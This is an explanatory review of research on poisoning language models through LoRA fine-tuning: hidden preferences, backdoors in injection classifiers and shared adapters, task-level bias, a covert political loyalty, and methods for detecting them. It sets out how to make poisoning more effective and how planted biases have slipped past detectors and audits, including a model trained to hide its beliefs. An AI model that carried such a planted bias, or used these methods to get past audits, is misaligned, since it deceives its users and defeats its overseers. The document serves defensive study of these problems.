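Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per dataset at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The table shows how often the students named their teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Base model | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
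| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

The preference for each animal peaked at a middle rank, and full fine-tuning had no effect. Nief and colleagues also called the effect fragile because it depended on context. The system prompt acted rather like a trigger. A rank-8 student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's own. For students trained with Qwen's prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference for cats and eagles.

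The comparison across ranks has a flaw, though. It used the same learning rate throughout, and one learning rate does not produce the same amount of learning at every rank. LoRA scales its correction BAx by a factor α/r, which Nief and colleagues kept at 1 by setting α equal to the rank. Write *u* = Ax for the *r* numbers that A passes to B, which starts at zero. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradients so that in the first step every entry of B moves by about the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient. For a single training example, output *i* of the layer then changes by

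$$\Delta y_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{r}|u_j| \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,r\,\bar{u}$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and *ū* is the average size of the entries of *u*. The change is proportional to the rank, so the first step moves the output 64 times as far at rank 64 as at rank 1. Later steps are messier, because A moves too and examples pull in different directions. But Feng and colleagues found the same tendency in practice: the best learning rate falls as the rank grows.

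The rise in the hump is therefore an artefact of the shared learning rate, while the fall is a real effect of rank. Training lasted about 455 steps (10,000 examples, three passes, 66 examples at a time), and at the lowest ranks the steps were so short that the student had barely changed by the end. At a middle rank, the same learning rate gives longer steps, and the preference appears. Step length can't explain the fall at high ranks, because Feng and colleagues found that rank-256 students acquired little of the preference at any learning rate they tried.

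Feng and colleagues first reproduced the hump using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the hump disappeared, and the preference was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The same decline appeared for owls, dogs and dolphins, although Nief and colleagues had found no effect for dolphins.

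Tuning the learning rate also allowed students at rank 1 to acquire preferences for rabbits, frogs and kangaroos, which had seemed impossible to implant. This worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, higher than those that suit cats, and students still did not acquire a preference for leopards. Perhaps eagles also need higher learning rates, which would explain why their peak in the table is at a higher rank than the cat's. The result also weakens one piece of evidence for the steering-vector account, namely that students could not pick up certain preferences, including those for rabbits and frogs.

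The 87% is a best case, since it comes from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. An engineer unaware of the preference would choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples, so Feng and colleagues also selected rates that way. For cats and dolphins, the preference still weakened as the LoRA rank rose. For owls and dogs, the rates with the lowest held-out loss were too low to pass on much preference at any rank, so the engineer would have avoided most of it by chance. These comparisons used one seed. On the Phantom Transfer corpora, the two ways of choosing the learning rate gave mostly the same curves, and every LoRA rank still acquired more of the preference than full fine-tuning did.

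### Penalties and new examples

Feng and colleagues suspected that a low rank works by restraining the student, in which case other restraints should work too. They tried weight penalties, which shrink the trained weights a little after every step. The L2 penalty multiplies each weight θ by a number just below 1:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

where λ sets the strength. If ηλ is 0.02 (an invented value), a weight that no further example pushes on shrinks to 13% of its size in 100 steps, while a weight that every batch pushes the same way keeps most of its growth. The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount instead and sets small weights to zero.

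After 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student without a penalty never named cats. With an L2 penalty, such a student named them 78% of the time, and with an L1 penalty 80%, compared with 62% for a rank-8 student without a penalty. On the pro-Catholic answers from Phantom Transfer, the L2 penalty raised a rank-256 student from 26% to 52%, about the level of rank 8, but raised a fully fine-tuned student only from 14% to 21%. Constraining the student helps only up to a point. In DPO on selected pairs, raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 (which keeps the student closer to the reference model) strengthened the preference for owls, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of the gain.

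The number of different examples mattered more than the rank. With 500,000 sequences, students came to strongly prefer cats at every rank Feng and colleagues tested, and with full fine-tuning too. Full fine-tuning needed the most data, and took a million sequences to implant a preference for dogs. A million sequences also produced a faint effect between model families. A Llama student trained on that many of Qwen's sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students named them in 57–80%.

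A larger dataset normally also means more training steps, which could have been the real cause. To separate the two, Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, or 400,000 presentations. The students could reproduce their training answers within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new sequences. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it stayed far below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 different sequences, which is about an eighth as many presentations. In a stricter test, they held the rank at 8 and used plain gradient descent, without AdamW's rescaling. Students acquired the preference after about 4,500 steps on 100,000 different sequences, but not after the same number of steps on 10,000 repeated ones.

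### Why restraint might help

A student can match its teacher's numbers by memorising individual sequences or by learning the general bias that led the teacher to choose them. Memorising takes a separate adjustment for every sequence. Learning the bias may take only one, and if the bias comes from the owl instruction, the student also learns the preference for owls. A low rank limits how much the student can memorise, and a penalty discourages memorising. Each new example adds more to memorise, while a repeated example adds nothing. This is roughly the explanation of Feng and colleagues, who propose that constraining the student favours simple solutions and that adding a favourite animal is a simple change to a pretrained model.

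The trained weights partly support this. Feng and colleagues broke each student's weight change into directions, ordered by size, and kept only the largest one in each matrix. A rank-8 student that had named cats 62% of the time still named them 55% of the time. A penalised rank-256 student did as well with one direction (82%) as with its whole weight change (79%). Nief and colleagues had also found that the largest direction produced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

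A student can learn the preference without a compact change, however. The fully fine-tuned student that learned from a million sequences named owls 86% of the time, yet its change was spread over nearly 2,000 directions, and the largest eight produced only 19%. The explanation also risks being circular, because nobody has a measure of how simple a preference is that doesn't depend on whether a restrained student learns it.

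It makes the testable prediction that more complicated traits should need a higher rank. Feng and colleagues tried several kinds of trait and training data, tuning the learning rate each time.

| What the student could acquire | Trend across LoRA ranks | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal, numbers from a prompted teacher | Falls steadily from rank 1 to 256 | Almost none at 25,800 examples |
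| Favourite animal, numbers from a steered teacher | Flat from rank 1 to 256 | Weaker for owls and cats, about equal for dogs |
| Catholicism, Reagan or the UK, filtered answers | Flat or falling | Weakest for all three |
| Liking for owls, selected preference pairs | Flat or falling, depending on the dataset | Weaker wherever the liking transferred |
| Skill at counting letters | About equal from rank 1 to 128 | About half the gain |
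| Answering in French after a female name | Strongest at ranks 3 to 8 | None |

The French backdoor fits the prediction, since the teacher's adapter needed about three directions to represent it. But Feng and colleagues had only one teacher for each of the two complex traits, so the best rank may reflect the teacher's adapter rather than the trait's complexity. Full fine-tuning transferred the steered teachers' preferences with only 10,000 sequences, which is a reason not to draw a general rule about full fine-tuning.

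The most consistent result in the table, shown in the last column, is that full fine-tuning was less effective than LoRA at implanting preferences in nearly every setting. In the PoisonForge experiments, which planted a bias in a single task, LoRA also did better, at 43.1% against 4.7% for full fine-tuning.

### When a higher rank helps the attacker

Low rank looks less dangerous when the poison is visible. Lelle used LoRA to turn a small Qwen model into a filter that labels each prompt as benign or as an injection (text written to hijack an AI system). Each poisoned example placed a citation of an RFC (a numbered document about internet standards) before an injection and labeled it "benign". At rank 16, adding 25 such examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the filter miss every test injection that followed the citation. The filter was 95.7% accurate on ordinary prompts, the same as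 an adapter trained without poison. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect.

The same 25 examples worked only 53% of the time at rank 8, but every time at rank 32. Lelle also used one learning rate for all ranks, but this is less of a problem here than it was for the hump. Lelle kept α fixed, so the factor α/r shrank as the rank grew, which should roughly cancel the growth in step size calculated above. That makes it more likely that rank 8 lacked capacity, though only a test with several learning rates could confirm it. The model also has to learn an exception here, because the same injection needs opposite labels with and without the citation.

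Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA Users Beware* that the effect of rank can reverse as the amount of poison changes. They studied classifiers and inserted words unrelated to the task into the training texts of one class. A single date per text was enough to control nearly all of a model's predictions. The base model had split 25,000 test texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes. After rank-64 training with a date in every text of the first class, the model put 24,686 of the test texts in that class when they contained a date. When the training texts of the second class contained the date instead, the model put 24,488 in the second class.

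*LoRA Users Beware*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, then varies the rank with half of the samples altered and compares accuracy on test texts with and without the inserted words. When one word was inserted per text, models with higher ranks relied on it more. When the inserted words made up 10% of each text, models with higher ranks generally relied on them less. The paper's abstract warns that more efficient LoRA set-ups are more vulnerable to aggressive attacks. This matches the 10% results, but raising the rank as a defence would make a model more vulnerable to a single inserted word.

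Grammar checkers and paraphrasing did not reliably remove the inserted words and sometimes treated them as meaningful content. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest monitoring how widely the model's attention is spread over a text, because when a model relies on one word, its attention concentrates on that word.

### Adapters from strangers

LoRA also matters because of how people share it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *LoRATK* that few people adopt a whole language model from an unknown publisher, but many will try an unknown adapter because adapters are easy to try. An early version of *LoRATK* (2024) reports adapters for Llama 2 that did an advertised job but also carried a planted bias. In the sentiment test, a clean maths adapter gave positive responses 76% of the time and a poisoned one 32%. Their scores on maths problems were nearly the same, at 30.2% and 29.3%, so someone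 who tested only the maths would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned adapter.

Testing for the backdoor itself is hard because the downloader doesn't know the trigger, and the publisher may not fully know it either. With 50 poisoned examples, Lelle's Qwen filter responded to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other technical standards only 17% of the time. A small Llama model trained on the same kind of poisoned data instead responded to "per", the first word of the planted citation, and let through 85–90% of injections that followed a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory".

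Lelle tested two ways to find such adapters, using 30 poisoned ones and four clean ones. The first puts various phrases in front of known injections and looks for a phrase that lets far more of them through than average. It caught all 30 when the phrases included any RFC citation, and 25 when they included none. Its threshold also worked on a larger Qwen model and on Llama. The second measures how unevenly the adapter changes different parts of the network, without running the model. It also caught all 30, but on the larger Qwen model it did little better than chance, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. Its threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold set at rank 16 flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32.

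Lelle set each method's threshold just above the highest score among the four clean adapters in the main test, so neither method could raise a false alarm on them. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than those four and triggering a false alarm.

Users often fine-tune a downloaded adapter further, which might remove the bias. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested this in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, using rank-32 adapters that refused harmless questions about a chosen group (men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers). When refusals made up 12% of the training data, Llama-2-7B refused 90.5% of questions about the targets on average, while models trained this way refused only about 2% of questions on other harmless topics. Several published detection methods also failed to detect the poisoned adapters.

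Al Mamun and colleagues then trained the poisoned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% about men, 20% about lawyers and 19% about gamers. Most of the bias had gone, but few users would train for that long, so more of it would probably remain in practice. Cricket examples also do little to train away a refusal to discuss Democrats. Training on answers about Democrats would presumably work better, but the user would have to know that Democrats were the target.

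In a more realistic test, they poisoned 1% of an adapter's data and then trained the model for 50 passes on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The resulting medical assistant refused 23% of questions from patients who said they were South Asian, but very few of the same questions from other patients.

### Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA often makes a simple hidden preference easier to implant, especially from a small dataset, but this doesn't mean full fine-tuning is safe. Full fine-tuning gives some protection when the data consists of a few tens of thousands of examples from a teacher with a hidden preference, but that protection disappears as the dataset grows. No single LoRA rank is safest, because a favourite animal was easiest to implant at rank 1, while an RFC backdoor was harder to implant at rank 8 than at rank 16. Cost and quality on the task are still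 better grounds for choosing a training method than resistance to hidden preferences.

The results are more useful for testing a dataset before a large training run. Full fine-tuning on a small sample could easily miss a preference. A better test would train LoRA students that take little compute, at rank 1 and at a moderate rank, each at several learning rates, alongside controls trained the same way on data from a trusted source. The finished model needs a separate test under the system prompt it will run with.

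## Bias planted in one task and found by comparing outputs

In task-level poisoning, a model inserts chosen content into its answers on one kind of task, such as writing poems, and behaves normally on others. This differs from a bias tied to a topic, such as a preference for one politician that can appear whenever a conversation turns to politics. Task-level bias needs no trigger string because asking for a poem is enough to produce it. Ordinary users will trigger it without knowing, but an auditor who tests only summaries and emails will miss it.

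Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, measured how easily such a bias takes hold. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from one other task, so about 1% of the data was poisoned. The poisoned task was writing a poem from a title, expanding a summary into a story, or writing a story around given facts. The poisoned answers contained a target, which was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some corpora every poisoned answer used the same word, such as "Guatemala", and in others the answers drew on a category, such as Central American countries. Three tasks, 12 models, four kinds of target and six combinations of wording, repetition and length gave 864 configurations.

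In poems of up to 500 words, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% with whichever of the 16 corpora worked best on them, and Qwen3-8B reached 91.5%, but the average is a better guide to what a typical corpus does. The averages for the other two tasks were lower, at 22.0% for expanding summaries and 12.3% for stories built around facts. The leakage rate on poems averaged 0.47%, and scores on three standard benchmarks moved by about one point, so the problem would not have shown up in routine testing.

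The attack used only ten poisoned examples, but none of the 1,000 clean examples came from the target task. The model therefore never saw a poem without the planted content during fine-tuning, and the task worked much like a trigger. A company whose data also contained a few hundred clean poems would presumably see a weaker effect. The reported success rates also don't subtract a control model's rate, although one of the planted words, "birds", appears in many poems anyway.

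### What makes the poisoning work

When each poisoned answer mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once, average success on poems rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Planting a category instead of a fixed word worked very well when the category was years, but badly when it was male pop singers. The poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of which had never appeared in the poisoned data, so they had learned to mention years in general. With male pop singers, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen, and success was only 12.7%, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name.

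Long answers were harder to poison. With one mention per answer, the success rate fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since one word is a tiny part of a long text. A predictable position seems to matter too. When they kept the length at 1,000 words but always placed the planted year near the start, Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 13.2% to 45.6%, even though the year was just as diluted. Placing it near the end also helped.

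The table shows the rank correlation between each setting and success across all 864 configurations. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship.

| Setting | Correlation with success | With the other settings held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | −0.43 | −0.40 |
| Task | +0.41 | +0.46 |
| Mentions per answer | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| Kind of target | +0.21 | +0.26 |
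| Category rather than fixed word | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Model size | +0.06 | +0.05 |

Length was the best predictor in the simple correlations, but task was the best once the other settings were held constant. A classifier trained only on the poem results relied most on the number of mentions. Model size was a poor predictor in every analysis, so there is no reason to expect a 32-billion-weight model to resist better than a small one.

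The classifier sorted configurations into high, medium and low success, and was right 71.2% of the time on poems for models it had not seen. On the other two tasks it was right only 47.9% and 37.8% of the time. Adding the average length of the task's input raised these two figures to 74.7% and 82.6%, but that feature had only three values, one for each task. A fourth task, writing dialogue, had the longest inputs and was still easier to poison than writing stories around facts.

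### Training method and the tokens that count

The figures of 43.1% for LoRA and 4.7% for full fine-tuning come from three models that Sun and colleagues trained both ways. They again attribute the difference to dilution, with ten poisoned examples keeping some influence in LoRA's few directions but losing it when the update spreads over all the weights. However, they used only one learning rate for each method, and *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a later paper from the same group, suggests that the rate matters. It reports on 72 Llama models, each fully fine-tuned on 50 or 100 poisoned examples. None of the 36 models trained at the lower of two learning rates produced the planted content in 60% of answers, but 16 of the 36 trained at double that rate did. Any protection from full fine-tuning therefore depends on the learning rate, which a company would normally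 choose for other reasons.

*PoisonForge* trained its models only to predict the answers. When the loss also covered the prompt tokens, average success fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The prompts contain no planted content, and the researchers say that learning to predict them takes up part of the training signal that would otherwise teach the bias. They suggest including prompt tokens in the loss as a simple defence, but its effect varied by model. Success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% in Qwen2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% in Gemma-2-9B.

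### Comparing a model with its base

Someone auditing a finished model does not know which task was poisoned or what content was planted. *Localize-and-Detect* looks for both using only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, including their next-token probabilities.

It begins with a list of 141 candidate tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. The base model writes a short continuation of every prompt, and both models then read the same text and give their probabilities for each next token. If these are *p* for one model and *q* for the other, the gap between them at one position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

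$$D=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

where the sums run over all tokens *v*. The divergence is zero when the models agree and 0.69 when they have no likely token in common. If only two tokens were possible and the base gave them 90% and 10% while the fine-tuned model gave them 60% and 40%, it would be about 0.06. The method averages this over each task and shortlists the three tasks with the largest averages. An auditor who can see only the five most likely tokens, as many commercial services allow, gets nearly the same shortlist.

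Clean fine-tuning also produces such gaps, so the method next samples up to 90 answers from each model on every shortlisted task. It searches for phrases of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers, never appear in the base model's, and contain at least one meaningful word that is new to the task. If such a phrase appears in 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the method reports that model as poisoned. One model trained to put Guatemala into poems used the word in 87% of them.

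Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, all trained with LoRA on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. Some corpora planted a whole sentence instead of a word or a category.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task on the shortlist | 73 | 81 |
| Detected when the auditor knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Correct task reported | 56 | 61 |
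| Wrong task reported | 1 | 20 |
| Reported as clean | 51 | 27 |

The method identified the right task for 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. The 20 wrong reports for Qwen should not count as partial successes, because 19 of them gave the same dialogue-summarising task, which was part of the clean training data and also set off a false alarm on an unpoisoned Qwen model.

Most of the missed models had a weak bias. Given the right task, the phrase search caught 49 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers, but only 15 of the other 55. This is partly because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to call an attack successful and to flag a model. A shopping assistant that inserted one brand into 40% of its answers would probably go undetected, though its owner would still consider that harmful. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised the number of correct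 reports for Llama from 56 to 65 without flagging any more of the 30 clean models in the main test.

### What the clean models control for

Some of those 30 clean models trained only on the 20 ordinary tasks, which controls for the changes that any fine-tuning makes. Others also trained on examples of the target task with their original answers, which controls for learning the task. This second control is necessary because the target task can rank high on the shortlist even for a clean model. In a small comparison using five prompts per task, the poem task ranked third for both the poisoned model and its clean counterpart. The other two tasks in that comparison ranked 26 and 28 places higher for the poisoned model than for its clean counterpart.

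The full method flagged one of the 30 clean models, and it flagged the same one when the researchers sampled new answers. On these models, the phrase search raised no false alarms across 430 tasks chosen in advance, but it would have raised 96 without the comparison to the base model. Among another 48 clean models, each trained on a different extra task, the method flagged one or two per run. One flagged model had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to a task about describing tables, and nothing in the outputs distinguishes such a habit from a planted word.

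The sample of 30 is small, so one false alarm is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The researchers had also refined their rules for phrases after looking at false alarms on these same models, so the real rate may be higher.

The comparison between matched models also does not control for style. A language model wrote the poisoned answers, while the clean models learned from the dataset's original ones. Of the 64 Llama models that the phrase search caught, 15 crossed the threshold only because of other words that recurred in the poisoned answers. One had learned to mention Central American countries in poems, but it crossed the threshold because of "shiny", which appeared in 74% of its poems, compared with 52% for "Costa Rica". Harmless poems by the same language model might have taught the same habit. A control trained on such poems would show how many of the 15 detections were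 due to the poisoning.

### Where the comparison fails

The poisoned task has to be on the candidate list. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Testing more tasks does not easily fix this, because running the phrase search on all 141 tasks wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

A model trained on many tasks is also harder to audit, because its clean tasks can take up places on the shortlist. With 20 clean training tasks, the method identified the poisoned task for 8 of 12 models. With 100, it did so for only one, although a shortlist of ten included the poisoned task for 8. The search also works poorly on long answers. Even when the auditor knew the task, the search detected only 5 of 36 Llama models poisoned on long stories. It missed two of the three models that had learned to insert "birds" into poems, because the base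 model already used the word there. An attacker who knew only that the search relies on repetition got a working bias past it in one of three trials.

In their tests, the bias did not always stay within one task. The planted content was rare when averaged over the other 140 tasks, as in *PoisonForge*, but 23 of the 108 Llama models produced it in at least 60% of answers on at least one of those tasks. A low average leakage rate can hide a few tasks where the bias is strong, and those tasks give an auditor more places to find it.

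Other methods look for telling words without requiring the auditor to choose a task first. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences between two models' logits, the raw scores from which they compute probabilities. One test model was taught 52 false beliefs about what reward models (which score answers during training) prefer, then trained to hide them. The method found words such as "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate. On Spanish text it found colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, so the auditor's choice of text still affects what the method finds.

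### Comparing a model with its peers

Customers of a closed product usually can't access its base model. *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents RAVEN, a method that compares the product with other companies' models instead. It looks for questions that one model answers the same way every time but most of the other models answer differently.

The test set has 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla. Each model answers every prompt six times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing. If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

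$$SE=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Six answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. If a single answer differs, the entropy is already 0.45. Min and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.3, so in practice all six answers have to agree. They report that moving the cutoff between 0.2 and 0.4 changes nothing, but with six answers it could not have. At least 60% of the peers must also disagree, which with four peers means three of them. RAVEN then ranks the flagged cases by a suspicion score out of 100:

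$$S=100\times(0.4\times\text{confidence}+0.6\times\text{divergence})$$

Confidence is 1 when the entropy is 0, and divergence measures how far a model's outputs differ from those of its peers. Suppose divergence is the share of peers that differ. A model whose outputs never vary, and that differs from three of its four peers, then gets 40 points for confidence and 45 for divergence, for a score of 85.

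To test whether RAVEN can find an implanted stance, Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA to be negative about a real public figure, whom they call Entity-X. The training data had 100 questions about this person with negative answers and 100 questions on other subjects with balanced answers. A language model rated the tone of new answers from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, answers about Entity-X scored 1.0 to 1.8 points lower than answers on other subjects, and RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the relevant prompts. The test set has 30 prompts about Entity-X, and no whole number of 30 prompts gives the lowest figure, 71.4%, so Min and colleagues probably calculated these percentages from fewer prompts.

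In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they varied the share of negative examples while keeping the size of the dataset fixed.

| Share of negative examples | Rating for Entity-X | Rating for other subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.20 | 3.63 | −1.43 |
| 75% | 2.22 | 3.73 | −1.51 |

Tripling the poison did not lower the rating for Entity-X. The difference grew slightly only because the judge rated the other subjects a little higher. This makes sense if the balanced examples never mention Entity-X, since they would then do little to dilute the bias, just as clean text that lacks a backdoor's trigger does little to weaken the backdoor.

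The table compares the same fine-tuned model's answers to two sets of questions, so the differences do not measure how much training changed it. Any model may give more negative answers to questions about a controversial person. RAVEN had already flagged the unmodified Llama-3.1 as negative about Entity-X on one prompt, with a score of 85. The fine-tuned version's flagged prompts averaged only slightly higher, at 87.5, but there were more of them. The researchers also used better controls, the models before fine-tuning and an adapter trained on the same data with shuffled labels, and report that neither showed the implanted shift.

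### Innocent reasons for standing out

RAVEN gave scores of 85 or more to 12 of the 1,800 combinations of model and prompt, and these came from four of the five unmodified models tested. Mistral-7B, for instance, consistently answered that no philosophical argument supports uncertainty about vaccination, while the other four models each gave such an argument. Nobody has shown that any of these models was poisoned.

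Min and colleagues name several harmless causes of a high RAVEN score. A model may have learned a one-sided view from its ordinary training data, or from fine-tuning meant to make it cautious or helpful. Its answers may also drift toward an idealised version of a concept, an effect they call prescriptive pull, which makes the answers uniform without any poisoning. A low sampling temperature, which reduces the randomness in each answer, can also make them uniform. And a model can disagree with other models because it is right. Min and colleagues therefore present RAVEN as a way to choose cases for human review, and do not treat a high score as proof of tampering.

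Because RAVEN compares a model with its peers, it also treats a slant that most of them share as normal, and a poisoned model that leans the same way will not stand out. It would probably also miss a model that mentions Guatemala in its poems, since six such poems can still differ in almost everything else. *Localize-and-Detect* is better suited to that case, but it could overlook a steady dislike of Entity-X if the model expressed it in enough different words. *VISTA* (2026) extends RAVEN's approach to models that read images, where the auditor has to vary the pictures as well as the questions.

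## A hidden loyalty to one politician and the audits that looked for it

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger described three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, that they had trained to serve one politician, whom their paper does not name. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user, even toward serious harm. With other users it should behave like a normal assistant and refuse such requests. Most users would therefore never encounter the loyalty, whereas a model that puts Guatemala into its poems does so for anyone who asks for a poem. To see the loyalty, an auditor has to play the right kind of user and name the right politician in the same conversation.

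### Three kinds of training conversation

Lamerton and Roger trained the models with LoRA at rank 16 on 60,237 conversations written by other language models. In about 65% of them, the user meets the condition, the politician is the target of the loyalty, and the assistant goes along with the user. The rest are negative examples, which look similar but end in a refusal. Some keep the politician but remove the condition, for instance by making the user only frustrated, while others keep the extreme user but substitute a different politician.

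Without negative examples, a model could fit the data by encouraging every extremist, or anyone who mentions the politician. Each kind of negative example rules out one of these shortcuts. To measure their effect, Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7B model on the positive examples alone.

They tested all four models on conversations written by Grok-4, which wrote none of the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each conversation turn by turn, and a conversation counted as loyal if at least one turn was loyal. Selectivity is the share of non-qualifying conversations in which the loyalty stays hidden.

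| Model | Loyalty appears when it should | Selectivity for the condition | Selectivity for the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, positives only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Model size made no visible difference. The negatives made the behaviour far more selective. They may also have lowered activation by a few points, though the intervals for the two 7B models overlap.

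The 78% for the positives-only model combines very different results for two groups of users. The model activated in 5 of 100 conversations with users who had no extreme views, but in 39 of 100 with extremists who wanted to act *against* the politician. It helped these extremists about half as often as it helped the politician's supporters, so it was hardly loyal. It also activated wrongly for other politicians, in 9 of 17 conversations about one but none of 11 about another. It did this most often for politicians whose politics resembled those of the intended one.

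These rates are somewhat too high because the judge produces false positives. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of them false positives. Three of the five were among the ten verdicts they checked that reported loyalty to the wrong politician. At that error rate, the positives-only model would have activated for other politicians about 13% of the time, not 19%. The other two were among the 14 positive verdicts they checked on qualifying conversations, so the true activation rate of the main models could be nearer 60% than 70%.

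A password backdoor was much easier to install than the loyalty. Using the same LoRA set-up, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model to declare its love for the politician whenever it saw a fixed sentence. The model did so every time after 896 examples, whereas the loyalty took the full set of some 60,000 conversations. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyalty, which requires the model to judge what kind of person it is talking to and whom the proposed action would help. The model took longer to learn to respond only to the password. After about 1,000 examples, it also declared its love in response to 21% of other inputs, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples.

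### What the auditor knows

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They began with five "static" methods, which use prompts written in advance: asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer, writing the first words of its private notes, dropping the chat format so that it continues a text, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. With ten prompts per method and three answers per prompt, each model gave 150 answers at each level. The last column shows the range across the three main models and the positives-only model.

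| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Everything | 4.7–16.7% |

Questioning the 7B model directly worked best at level 4, succeeding in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). The untrained models produced no detections at any level.

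Knowing the condition did not help auditors who did not know the politician's name, because a model trained to refuse to act on behalf of other politicians does not reveal its loyalty when an auditor guesses the wrong name. The positives-only model's behavior is less specific to one name. In an earlier, smaller round of automated audits, Lamerton and Roger found that it was the only trained model that stood out from the untrained ones at level 3.

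The static results depend on a strict definition of success. A confession counted only if the model named the politician, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models asked leading questions often invent secret loyalties, and a third of the answers their judge flagged were false alarms. But a model that admitted serving the politician and gave the wrong condition scored nothing, even though a real auditor would probably investigate that answer.

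A result of 0 in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 150 answers came from only 50 prompts. Also, the training taught the models to act on the loyalty, which does not necessarily make them able to describe it.

### When an untrained model looks loyal

Petri, the automated auditor, can test for the behaviour itself by playing a user over many turns. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level. Up to level 4, Petri scored trained and untrained models about the same. At level 5, the information given to Petri included what kind of user to play and which politician to support. Lamerton and Roger read these transcripts themselves and found loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the trained 1.5B model, 50% of the 7B, 40% of the 32B and 70% of the positives-only model. They also found it in 70% of audits of the untrained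 1.5B model.

That model had no hidden loyalty. The loyal behaviour consists of helping a user with a request, and a small model with weak safeguards often helps any user who insists. In one transcript it first advised against violence, then complied when Petri replied that its suggestions were too slow. Petri's prompts were always about the same politician, so every lapse looked like loyalty to that politician.

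A positive result on a model of this size therefore says little about whether someone implanted a loyalty. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a 1.5B model is the trained one, and then sees a loyal-looking transcript. The chance becomes

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.70}\approx 36\%$$

so the apparent discovery should make the auditor slightly *less* suspicious. The negative examples may have made the trained model more cautious in general. With 20 audits of each model, though, the difference is 30 points give or take 29, and it would be unwise to build much on its direction.

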